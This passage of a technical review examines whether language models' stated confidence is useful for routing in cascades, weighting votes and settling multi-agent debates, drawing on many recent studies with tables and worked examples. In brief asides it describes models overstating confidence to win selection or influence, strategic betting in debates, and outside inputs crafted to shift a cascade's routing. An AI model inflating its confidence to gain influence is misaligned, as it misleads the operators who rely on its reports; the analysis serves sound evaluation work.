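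| Small and large model | AUROC of confidence | Distinct confidence values | Share deferred | Kappa: small / cascade / large | Saving over large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 13 | 7% | 0.783 / 0.802 / 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 36 | 47% | 0.677 / 0.763 / 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 3 | 13% | 0.740 / 0.783 / 0.810 | 81% |

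For each pair, Burleigh looked for the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. The Claude and GPT cascades met this target, but no threshold worked for Gemini. Its small model used only three confidence values, nearly all at the top of the scale. Even a threshold of 99%, the highest tested, deferred just 13% of decisions, too few to close the gap.

The results suggest that the Gemini signal was mainly too coarse, rather than uninformative as Burleigh describes it. The small Gemini model's kappa was 0.25 on the decisions it deferred and 0.83 on those it kept, so lower scores did tend to go with worse verdicts. The Gemini cascade also closed about 60% of the gap between its two models, slightly more than the Claude cascade did. The Claude cascade met the target partly because Haiku was already close to Opus.

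The GPT cascade had to defer nearly half of the decisions. Burleigh attributes this to nano's underconfidence, but a threshold fitted to the data already corrects for scores that are uniformly too low. More likely, nano was so much less accurate than GPT-5.4 that the cascade had to defer more decisions to get within 0.02 of the large model.

These results show that stated confidence can work for routing, at least for seven criteria that human experts mostly agreed on. It was less reliable in cases where the experts disagreed, with AUROC falling to 0.62 for Haiku, 0.60 for nano and 0.51 for Flash-Lite. The right verdict is also less certain in those cases.

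*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) found stated confidence unusable for deciding which outputs to pass on, but agreement among repeated answers worked better. When five answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 disagreed too much, the system passed the question to the open model GPT-OSS. Passing on 45% of the 500 questions in this way raised the share of exactly correct answers from 46.2% to 55.2%.

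A similar choice arises within a single model that can answer directly or reason first. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, had models answer directly and then reason only if their confidence was low. With GPT-OSS-20B, stated confidence and the P(True) self-check often did worse than choosing at random which questions to reason about, while token-probability scores did better. With Qwen3-32B, P(True) was the best signal, and with the smaller Qwen3-8B no signal was consistently better than random. Using their best signals, the two larger models matched the accuracy of reasoning on every question while reasoning on 30% to 40% fewer. But an operator would have to find out which signal works for each model and task.

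### When the next model is no better

Even a useful confidence signal can make a cascade worse if the next model doesn't improve on the first. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested this with decision models, which choose a verdict from a fixed list and return a probability for each option. The models judged whether a response contained a particular type of hallucination. The cascades started with the most accurate model and passed its least confident cases to weaker ones, whereas most cascades start with the cheapest model.

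Deferring helped with three types of hallucination. For claims that contradict known facts, it raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hallucinated and clean responses) from 78.9% to 82.2%. For made-up facts and for claims not supported by a source document, it added about 2 points. These gains were largest when the first model deferred 20% to 30% of cases. For logical inconsistencies, every cascade that deferred any cases did worse than the first model alone. For failures to follow instructions, the best cascade gained 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

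Deferring to other models helped on factual contradictions but not on logical inconsistencies. The quality of the confidence signal doesn't explain this difference, because confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones equally well on both, with an average AUROC of 0.70 across the five models. A better explanation is that on logical inconsistencies, the later models were less able to improve on the first model's verdicts. The second model was more than 4 points less accurate than the first on these, but only about a point less accurate on factual contradictions. The models' errors on logical inconsistencies also overlapped heavily. The first model and each other model were both wrong in 51% to 57% of the cases that at least one of them got wrong.

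Liu and colleagues also measured the share of each model's errors that came with a confidence of at least 90%. It ranged from 10% to 47% among the decision models and was 69% for GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model that stated its own probabilities. A cascade that started with GPT-6 Sol and deferred only answers below 90% confidence would never send those errors to another model.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives the clearest case of a badly chosen next model. Its cascade had three tiers, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and the full GPT-4.1, and measured confidence by how many of a model's 50 sampled answers agreed. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly by majority vote.

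| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always nano | 0.30 |
| Always mini | 0.40 |
| Always GPT-4.1 | 0.33 |
| Best random routing | 0.34 |
| Best confidence cascade | 0.36 |
| Perfect routing | 0.44 |

The cascade did slightly better than random routing, so the signal had some value. But it sent the hardest questions to the most expensive model, which was less accurate than mini. On 77% of the GPQA science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. An operator who tested each model separately would have seen that mini alone was the better choice. Ding labels the routing results as GPQA results, but mini got about 51% of GPQA questions right elsewhere in the study, so the routing figures may also include the study's competition maths problems.

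The GPT-4.1 models are no longer current, but a small test on newer models found a similar pattern. On 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered more consistently than Sonnet 4.6 but got 58% right, compared with 63% for Sonnet. With so few questions, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

Agreement between different models may be a better signal. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a cascade accepted an answer when two cheap models agreed on it and otherwise consulted a panel of four. On every benchmark, it matched the accuracy of always using the full panel. It consulted the panel for only 3% of questions in GSM8K and 11% in MATH, a harder maths set, but for 60% to 70% on the most difficult benchmarks. Two models can still make the same mistake. In Ding's tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 15 of the same questions wrong, and on 10 of them they chose the same wrong option, which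 a system that relies on agreement would accept.

### When the model decides whether to delegate

A routing score can also change for reasons unrelated to the answer's quality. A model may overstate its confidence if it benefits from being selected. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forced Deferral* that outsiders can use the input to shift a cascade's confidence score and so change which model answers.

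Some systems have no separate threshold, and the model decides while reasoning whether to answer or ask for help. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested how expressions of confidence affect that decision. They let a model reason about a question, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of its reasoning. The model could continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool. Everything before the added sentence was identical, so the difference in tool use shows the sentence's effect.

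Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the models called the tool more often after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

The changes had little to do with whether the models needed help. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as appropriate if a model started delegating a question it had got wrong on its own, or started answering one itself that it had got right. In the open models, a median of 42% of changes were appropriate, only 2 percentage points better than if the same number of changes had been spread randomly across questions. For DeepSeek on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps, the sentence changed tool use by 70 points, but the choice of questions was 1.1 points worse than random.

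The experiment tests whether models override a misleading statement of confidence when they have reason to, and mostly they didn't. The researchers added the sentences without regard to whether the model was right, so a model that always followed them would score no better than random on this measure. The result therefore doesn't show that a model's own doubts are uninformative. Without any added sentence, the open models delegated somewhat more often on questions they couldn't solve, by a median of 5.6 points.

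Models can also fail to ask for help when there is no penalty for asking. In another test, the open models could consult an expert that the prompt described as always correct, but they still answered between 19% and 96% of questions themselves, depending on the model and the questions.

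## Weighting votes by confidence

Unlike a cascade, a voting system collects several answers to every question, and it can weight each answer by the model's stated confidence. The answers may be repeated samples from one model or single answers from different models. The risks differ between these two cases because different models don't share a confidence scale.

### Repeated samples from one model

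Researchers call the plain vote among one model's samples self-consistency. The model works through the question several times with some randomness, and the system returns the most frequent final answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues added confidence in a method they call confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC). After each of the m samples, a short prompt asks the model to rate what it has just written, which gives the scores c_1 to c_m. The system turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

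w_i = exp(c_i / T) / Σ exp(c_j / T), summed over all samples j

The method then adds up the weights for each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. The temperature T controls how strongly confidence affects the result. At a very high temperature, all the weights are equal, which gives the plain vote. Near zero, the method returns the most confident sample's answer.

Suppose three samples answer 12 with a confidence of 0.6, and two answer 15 with a confidence of 0.9. At a temperature (T) of 1, 12 wins with 53% of the weight. At T = 0.2, 15 wins with 75%. The winner changes at a T of about 0.74, so an operator has to tune T on questions with known answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues used 10% of their questions for this.

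Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. If the model added 0.2 to every score, the weights would stay the same, so uniform overconfidence does no harm. The method depends on how well the scores separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues measure this with within-question discrimination, which resembles AUROC but compares only pairs of responses to the same question. Random scores would get about 50% on this measure.

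The researchers tested four confidence signals on nine open models of 2 to 123 billion parameters, using four benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. The table shows averages for a vote among ten samples. The ECE figures are for scores already recalibrated with temperature scaling.

| Confidence signal | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Relative accuracy gain over plain vote | Samples a plain vote needs to match it |
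|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 0.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Token probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 0.8% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 1.1% | 18.6 |

The four signals rank in the same order by within-question discrimination as by gains, but not by ECE. P(True) worked best, but it depended heavily on the softmax step because its scores for different samples are very similar and need a low temperature to separate them. Without that step, it reduced the number of samples needed by 32% instead of 46%.

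The 46% saving in samples and the 1.1% gain in accuracy describe the same result, though the saving sounds much larger. A relative gain of 1.1% would raise an accuracy of 70.0% to 70.8%. Plain voting improves so slowly after the first few samples that it needs many more to gain even that much.

In *VecCISC*, Petullo, George and colleagues (2026) reran the method with stated confidence, using 20 samples per question, five models and five benchmarks. Confidence weighting beat the plain vote in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other. The gains averaged 0.6 percentage points and were at most 1.6.

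The number of tokens needed to rate confidence can differ greatly between versions of the method. Taubenfeld and colleagues' rating prompt adds about 20 tokens per sample, and the model replies with a single token. Petullo and colleagues sent each answer and its reasoning back to the model and asked it to think step by step before rating them. This rating step used 77% of all the tokens. With the same total, an operator could have taken about four times as many samples for a plain vote.

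Drawing more samples doesn't correct a biased confidence signal. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *PETS* that as the number of samples grows without limit, a weighted vote selects the answer with the largest product of frequency and average weight. Suppose the right answer appears in 55% of samples with an average weight of 0.7, and a wrong answer appears in 45% with an average weight of 0.9. The products are 0.385 and 0.405, so the weighted vote becomes increasingly likely to return the wrong answer as samples accumulate, even though a plain vote would settle on the right one.

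### A study where weighting rarely changed the answer

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports a much less favourable result. Althoubi took eight samples per question from eight open models on 1,171 questions. Three of the five benchmarks were open-answer mathematics problems, and the other two, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, were multiple-choice. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each count as two of the eight models, one with reasoning on and one with it off.

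Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes. Six used a single signal: a probe of the model's own assessment, token entropy, token probability, response length, agreement among samples, or the number of hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh combined all six signals using a formula fitted on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

Weighting votes by confidence was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of seven methods, eight models and five benchmarks, after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result on 98.5% of 65,576 decisions. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

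This is good evidence that weighting made little difference, but it doesn't show that weighting had no effect. The two votes differed on only 1,010 decisions, or fewer than four per combination on average. With four such decisions, the weighted vote would win all of them by chance one time in 16. Most combinations therefore had almost no chance of passing a significance test, as Althoubi acknowledges. The 56.3% figure implies a net gain of about 0.2 percentage points, even if the plain vote was right every time the weighted vote was wrong. That gain is uncertain because the seven methods voted on the same samples, so their results aren't independent.

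Some of the 98.5% also follows from the arithmetic of voting. Weighting votes by agreement can never overturn a majority. If each vote is weighted by the number of samples that share its answer, a majority of 5 to 3 becomes 25 to 9. Other weights can overturn a 5 to 3 majority only if the minority's average weight is more than two-thirds higher than the majority's. Raw scores of 0.95 and 0.90 are far too close for that. A low softmax temperature can enlarge such small differences enough to change the result, which is part of what CISC does.

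### Why wrong answers coincide

A plain vote can succeed even when most samples are wrong, if the wrong answers differ. Suppose three of eight samples are right. The right answer wins if the other five samples each give a different wrong answer, but loses if they all give the same one.

Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples for a question give the same answer:

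C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers a

Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that gave the wrong answer a. If four of six wrong samples give one answer and the other two give another, the index is (12 + 2)/30 = 0.47. The index is 0 if all the wrong answers differ and 1 if they are all the same.

Switching on reasoning in the two Qwen3 models raised the index on all five benchmarks, by a median of 0.13. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500 and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. Because the same network answered in both modes, differences in size or training data can't explain the change. But the models make fewer errors when reasoning, so the two averages cover different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes produced at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons had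 too few such questions, and the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.12.

The study's evidence for the pattern is stronger than its evidence for the cause. One plausible explanation is that a model answering without reasoning often guesses, and its guesses differ from one attempt to the next. A model that works through the problem avoids many careless errors. The errors that remain may come from a misreading or a false belief that leads every attempt to the same wrong answer.

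Reasoning also reduces the number of questions on which the spread of errors can change the vote's result. Fewer than half of the samples were right on an average of 37% of questions with reasoning off, and 14% with it on. This offsets the greater concentration of errors, so voting didn't become less useful overall. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

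A confidence signal can change meaning when reasoning is turned on. In the fitted combination of six signals, the token probability of Qwen3-8B's answer had a weight of +0.13 with reasoning off and −0.18 with it on. With reasoning on, a more probable answer was therefore treated as more likely to be wrong, given the other five signals. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning has already committed the model to an answer before it writes the answer down. The probability would then reflect how firm that commitment is, much as Kumaran found for stated confidence. However, the weights come from a single fit without margins of error, and in Qwen3-32B the weight was negative in both modes.

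The study has other limits. The share of close votes could be different with more than eight samples. The study tested only weighting, in which every sample keeps a vote, so the results don't cover systems that discard the least confident samples and count the rest. None of the seven methods used a percentage stated by the model.

### What could reconcile the results

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports a larger benefit in a small test. GPT-4.1 nano answered each question in eight classification tasks 16 times. Accuracy was 73.1% with a plain majority vote, 75.3% with votes weighted by three confidence phrases, and 78.3% with votes weighted by a confidence score from 0 to 10. The scores also varied much more than the phrases, so they could distinguish between more of the samples.

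The study presents this test only as an illustration, and the weighting may not explain the gain. The plain vote used samples from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and asking for a score may have changed the answers themselves. A plain vote over the answers that came with scores would have separated this effect from that of the weighting. Asking for confidence didn't affect accuracy in the study's main experiments, but those used other models.

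In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) tested confidence weighting on search agents, which look up documents before they answer. Five models each made eight attempts at every question on four benchmarks. The weighting method, DeepConf, scores an attempt by the token probabilities in its least confident stretch of 1,024 tokens. It was more accurate than a simple majority vote in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, equal in six and worse in two. The average gain was 0.9 points. Since each benchmark had at most about 150 questions for most models, several of these gains amount to a single question.

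Kook and colleagues attribute the weak result to copying. A model gives a high probability to words it copies from a document in its context, whether or not the document is relevant. On a benchmark with a fixed set of documents, one model copied 93% of the content tokens in its median attempt. As copying increased, the confidence scores of different attempts at the same question became more alike, so the vote had little basis for favoring one attempt over another. Similar scores can't be the whole problem, however, because when the researchers excluded the copied tokens, the scores spread out again but didn't get better at separating right attempts from wrong ones.

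Kook and colleagues also weighted the same attempts by how much of each final answer's wording appeared in the best-matching document the agent had found. This matched or beat DeepConf in all 20 combinations. For the same model and benchmark, accuracy was 62.0% with a simple majority, 65.7% with DeepConf and 71.1% with the document measure. So even with only eight samples, a weighted vote can be substantially more accurate than a simple majority if the weights carry the right information. The document measure still gives a high weight to an answer that repeats a relevant document but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

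Apart from the test with GPT-4.1 nano, the results disagree less than their descriptions suggest. Average gains from confidence weighting were about 0.2 to 1 percentage point. Taubenfeld and colleagues had more than 17,000 questions for each model, enough to detect an effect of that size. Althoubi's largest benchmark had 500, too few to detect it when the weighted and unweighted votes so rarely differ.

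Real differences between models probably also affect how much weighting helps. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models with almost identical accuracy on single answers. A model trained to give useful confidence scores during its reasoning gained more from weighting than one trained only to answer correctly. An operator therefore can't predict the gain from a model's accuracy, but can easily measure it by running weighted and unweighted votes on the same sampled responses to questions with known answers.

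### The log-odds rule for different models

Different models can have very different accuracies, which gives a stronger reason to weight their votes. The classical rule gives each voter a weight equal to the log-odds of its accuracy p:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The weight is 0 for a voter that is right half the time, 0.85 at 70%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. A voter that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other answer.

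*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the rule for a question with two possible answers. Suppose both answers are equally likely at the start, and the voters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. A voter with accuracy p votes yes with probability p if the true answer is yes, and with probability 1 − p if it is no. A yes vote from that voter therefore multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the weighted vote. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors when the votes are independent and the accuracies are known, as Berend and Kontorovich explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013).

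For questions with K options and equally likely wrong answers, the weight becomes ln(p(K − 1)/(1 − p)). A model that is right 40% of the time on four-option questions has a positive weight, 0.69, because it does better than the 25% expected from guessing. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) notes that when all voters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain majority vote is optimal. This is the usual argument for a plain vote among samples from one model.

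The rule needs each voter's real accuracy. Using stated confidence instead can seriously harm the result. Suppose models X and Y are each right 70% of the time and state 75% confidence, while model Z is right 60% of the time and states 99% confidence. All three models vote independently on questions with two options.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Weight from accuracy | Weight from stated confidence |
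|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 75% | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Y | 70% | 75% | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Z | 60% | 99% | 0.41 | 4.60 |

Weights based on stated confidence give X and Y a combined 2.20 and Z 4.60, so Z decides every question. The group is then right 60% of the time, less often than X or Y alone. A plain majority is right when X and Y are both right, or when exactly one of them is right and Z agrees with it, which has a probability of 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.6 = 74.2%. Weights based on actual accuracy lead to the same decisions as a plain majority, and so to the same 74.2%.

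Two independent votes at 75% together carry the same weight as one at 90%, so Z would decide the outcome with any stated confidence above 90%. The log-odds curve is so steep near the top that going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to a model's weight, more than X and Y have together. At 100% the weight is infinite. A model that benefits from influence can therefore gain a lot of it by exaggerating, whether it states a confidence or places a wager.

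Linear weights, which add up the confidences themselves, limit this damage. X and Y have a combined weight of 1.50 against Z's 0.99, so Z can't outvote them and the group is again right 74.2% of the time. But one model can still outvote two others under linear weights, as in the Suez Canal example, where a model with a confidence of 0.95 outvoted two with a combined confidence of 0.90.

The protection from linear weights also makes the group less accurate when Z's confidence is justified. If Z really were right 99% of the time, the group's answer under log-odds weights would always match Z's, so the group would also be right 99% of the time. With linear weights, X and Y would still overrule Z whenever they agreed, and the group would be right only 90.6% of the time. An operator should therefore use log-odds weights only with accuracies measured on questions with known answers.

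In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined the votes of nine models with up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions. A plain vote was right 63.0% of the time, because the weaker models often outvoted the stronger ones. Giving each model a log-odds weight based on its accuracy on other questions with known answers raised this to 73.0%. But the best single model scored 75.0%, so an operator who had measured the accuracies would have done better to use that model alone.

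Rozza and colleagues found that the group beat the best model only when they used the distribution of each model's answers over eight samples rather than a single answer. This let a model split its vote between two answers. The group then scored 71.4% with equal weights and 76.2% with weights based on measured accuracy.

They also estimated the models' reliability without using known answers. Their procedure starts with a guess at each model's reliability and uses it to calculate how likely each candidate answer is to be right. It then sets each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In effect, a model gets more weight when it agrees with other highly weighted models. The resulting vote was right 72.3% of the time with single answers and 76.9% with distributions, about the same as with measured accuracies.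 Models don't have to state their confidence for this, so a model can't gain weight by overstating it.

### Putting different models on one scale

Weighting a model's votes by its measured accuracy gives them the same weight on every question. Stated confidence could add information about individual questions, but the operator first has to put the models' confidence scores on a common scale. ReConcile, an early system in which different models discuss a question and then take a weighted vote, rescales the scores before using them as weights.

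Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, fit a separate correction for each model with a method called beta calibration. It converts a raw confidence p into

corrected confidence = σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. The three constants a, b and c come from a small set of questions on which the researchers know whether the model was right. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the confidence stays as it was. A negative c lowers all the values, while smaller values of a and b pull extreme ones toward the middle.

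Recalibration would fix the vote between X, Y and Z. If Z always states 99%, recalibration lowers this to 60%, so Z can no longer outvote the other two. For the vote to do better than a plain majority, Z's confidence also has to tend to be higher when its answer is right.

Suppose that in every 100 questions, Z states 99% on 20 and gets 18 right, and states 95% on the other 80 and gets 42 right. It is still right 60% of the time. With the raw confidences, Z outvotes X and Y on every question, so the group is also right 60% of the time. After recalibration, 99% becomes 90% and 95% becomes 52.5%. Z then overrules X and Y only on the 20 questions where it is usually right, and the group's accuracy rises to 74.8%. That is only 0.6 points higher than a plain majority vote would achieve.

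A correction fitted on one family of models may not work for another. Althoubi fitted the combination of six signals on one family and applied it to the others. The formula fitted on Gemma 3 models had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo 3 models, compared with 0.097 for a formula fitted on Olmo 3 itself. The ranking of answers worsened much less, with an AUROC of 0.837 compared with 0.870. That ranking would be good enough for setting a new threshold on a single model, but in a vote between models, a calibration error this large can give one family far too much influence.

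This was the worst of the six transfers between families. A formula fitted on Qwen3 worked as well on Olmo 3 as Olmo 3's own formula, with the same ECE of 0.097. These results are for a combination of signals, and stated confidence may transfer better or worse. An operator can't tell in advance whether a formula will transfer well, so replacing one voter with a newer model means measuring confidence again for that voter.

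### Errors that the voters share

The log-odds rule can fail even with perfectly calibrated votes if the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and a fourth is right 85% of the time. The rule gives the first three a weight of 0.85 each and the fourth a weight of 1.73. If all four are independent, the fourth can outvote any two of the others but not all three, and the group is right 87.9% of the time.

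Now suppose the three weaker models are copies of each other and always give the same answer. Their combined weight of 2.54 outvotes the fourth model whenever they disagree with it, so the group is right only 70% of the time, even though every weight reflects the model's true accuracy. The fourth model alone would be right 85% of the time. Adjusting each model's confidence separately cannot reveal this error, because it comes from counting one piece of evidence three times.

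Real models fall between these extremes. Rozza and colleagues found that their nine models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining the votes still produced good choices, but the probabilities assigned to those choices were far too high, averaging 99.1% when 76.9% were right. The researchers also tried a formula that allowed for some questions having a tempting wrong answer that attracts several voters at once. This made the vote slightly less accurate, so accounting for shared errors takes more than adding them to the formula.

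Elahi and colleagues measured the effect of this double counting in 30 pairs of open models that had read each other's reasoning. If two independent models give the same answer with 80% confidence each, the combined probability is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%

To correct for overlap, the researchers multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount factor fitted on questions with known answers. The factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. In the example, the median factor lowers the combined confidence from 94% to 86%. In the experiments with stated confidence, the discount reduced the average ECE of the combined answer from 0.112 to 0.063. But it shrinks the evidence for every answer by the same factor, so it doesn't change which answer wins. When both models make the same mistake, the system still returns that mistake, with lower confidence.

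## Confidence inside debates and in front of judges

In a vote, a confidence score affects only how much an answer counts, but in a debate it can also change the answers, because the models read each other's responses and then answer again. In the Suez Canal example, P and Q might give up the correct 1869 because R reports 95% confidence in 1859. Even an unweighted majority vote would then return the wrong year.

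Confidence can affect a debate in three ways. The system can show each model's confidence score to the other debaters. It can also use the scores at the end to break ties or weight the final answers. Finally, a judge who picks the winner may see the scores or infer confidence from how firmly a debater writes.

### Both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on six policy motions. In each debate, both sides gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100, with instructions to think of the number as a bet in dollars.

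One side wins each debate, so accurate estimates of the chance of winning would average 50% across the two sides. This makes it possible to measure overconfidence without a judge. The models' estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the final speeches.

A model might reasonably expect to beat a weaker opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves and told each model that its opponent was equally capable.

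| Debate | Mean confidence after opening | Mean confidence after final speech | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Two sensible debaters could occasionally both believe they are ahead, because each model places its bet after seeing its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go slightly too far in calling it logically impossible for both sides to be above 75%. Sensible debaters couldn't both believe they are ahead on average, so mean confidence is the better evidence.

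Opening confidence was about the same whether bets were public (63.5%) or private (64.1%), and the difference was not statistically significant. If the models had been bluffing to intimidate their opponents, the public figure should have been higher. Individual cases show slight signs of strategy. When a model's private reasoning contained a numerical estimate, its bet differed from that estimate 20.4% of the time in public and 17.6% in private, and some models wrote that they were betting strategically.

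Confidence escalated less when the prompt told models to think about why the opponent could win. It rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, though the final figure was still 20 points too high.

These figures concern a model's chance of winning a policy debate, where there is no known right answer. They show that reading opposing arguments did not make the models less confident, but they don't show whether the more confident side was more often right.

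### Scores that barely differ

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested debates on questions with known answers. Ten copies of a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered each question, then revised their answers twice after reading the others' responses. Each response included a confidence score, and the copies saw the most confident responses first. The system returned the most common final answer and broke ties by comparing the total confidence for each tied answer.

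The confidence scores were almost useless for breaking ties. In the first round, 78.5% to 95.6% of scores were exactly 100, depending on the model. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten copies reported the same number. If two answers have four supporters each and everyone reports 100, their total scores are also tied, at 400 each. The order in which the agents saw the responses was often arbitrary too, because so many scores were equal.

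Debate made the scores even less informative. On difficult science, mathematics and accounting questions, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when each copy revised its answer alone. After a debate, the gap was 1.4 points. The gap was smaller after debate than after revising alone in all six combinations of model and question set. The worst case was Ministral on arithmetic with unusually large numbers, where the copies ended the debate with an average confidence of 98.1% but were right 14.4% of the time.

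Debate also lowered Qwen's accuracy on the difficult questions, from 66.7% with solitary revision to 60.7%. The experiment can't show whether the confidence scores contributed to this, because every debate included them. It seems more likely that the copies followed the majority, since the scores did so little to distinguish one response from another.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar narrowing in debates among three to seven models on a wider range of tasks. Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 10.5 points to 89.3 in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points to 93.1 in those that ended with a right one. Subtracting the gains gives starting averages of about 79 and 88, so the gap between the two groups shrank from almost 9 points to less than 4.

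Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because a model that starts at 79 has more room to rise than one that starts at 88. Confidence also seems to respond somewhat to good corrections. After a model changed its answer, its confidence rose by 10.6 points in debates that ended correctly and by 7.4 in those that didn't. Pitre and colleagues still advise against using stated confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to end a debate.

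*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) used GPT-5.5 Chat, the newest model in these experiments, for a panel of three agents. A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert judged whether the evidence supported a claim, then judged again after reading each other's arguments. The AUROC of their confidence rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second, so confidence became slightly more informative after discussion but remained a weak signal. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence and only 0.10 with correctness.

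The highest confidence scores were particularly misleading. Verdicts scored 0.9 or higher were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those scored between 0.6 and 0.7. A system that returned the most confident agent's verdict would often have picked the wrong agent.

### When confidence should move a group toward the truth

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a theoretical case for sharing confidence scores. It starts from a model of debate by Choi and colleagues (2025), in which an agent's belief works like a tally. An agent with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one has a 60% chance of giving the right answer. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds one count for that answer.

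If the other agent has the same belief, its answer is right 60% of the time. The first agent's belief in the right answer then becomes 7/11 with a probability of 60% and 6/11 with a probability of 40%, which averages 60%. This makes the belief a martingale, meaning that a single debate can raise or lower it, but on average the discussion doesn't improve it.

Zhu and colleagues change the size of the counts. Each answer adds its confidence, a number w between 0 and 1, instead of a full count. The new belief in the right answer is

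p′ = (a + W₁) / (S + W)

Here, a is the agent's current tally for the right answer and S is its total tally. W₁ is the confidence attached to the right answers it reads, and W is the confidence attached to all the answers it reads. In the example, suppose right answers come with a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones with 0.3. The belief becomes 6.9/10.9 after a right answer or 6/10.3 after a wrong one, and the average is now 61.3%. These small gains add up over several rounds.

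The theorem is that belief in the right answer rises on average if confidence is positively correlated with correctness. More exactly, right answers must receive a larger share of the total confidence than their share of the answers:

E[w × correct] / E[w] > p

In the example, right answers make up 60% of the answers and receive 82% of the confidence.

This condition isn't quite enough. In one example, two agents each start with one count for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, and each reads both agents' answers. Right answers have a confidence of 1.00 in 55% of cases and 0.01 in the rest, an average of about 0.55, while wrong answers always have 0.50. The condition holds, but the expected belief in the right answer falls from 50% to 49.6%. This happens because confidence in a right answer adds to the total as well as to the tally for that answer, so each further increase in confidence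 raises the belief by less. Wrong answers with a steady 0.50 therefore have more effect than right answers that vary between 1.00 and 0.01.

The theorem does hold under a stricter condition. For every confidence level, right answers must be at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed it, and for some levels they must be more likely.

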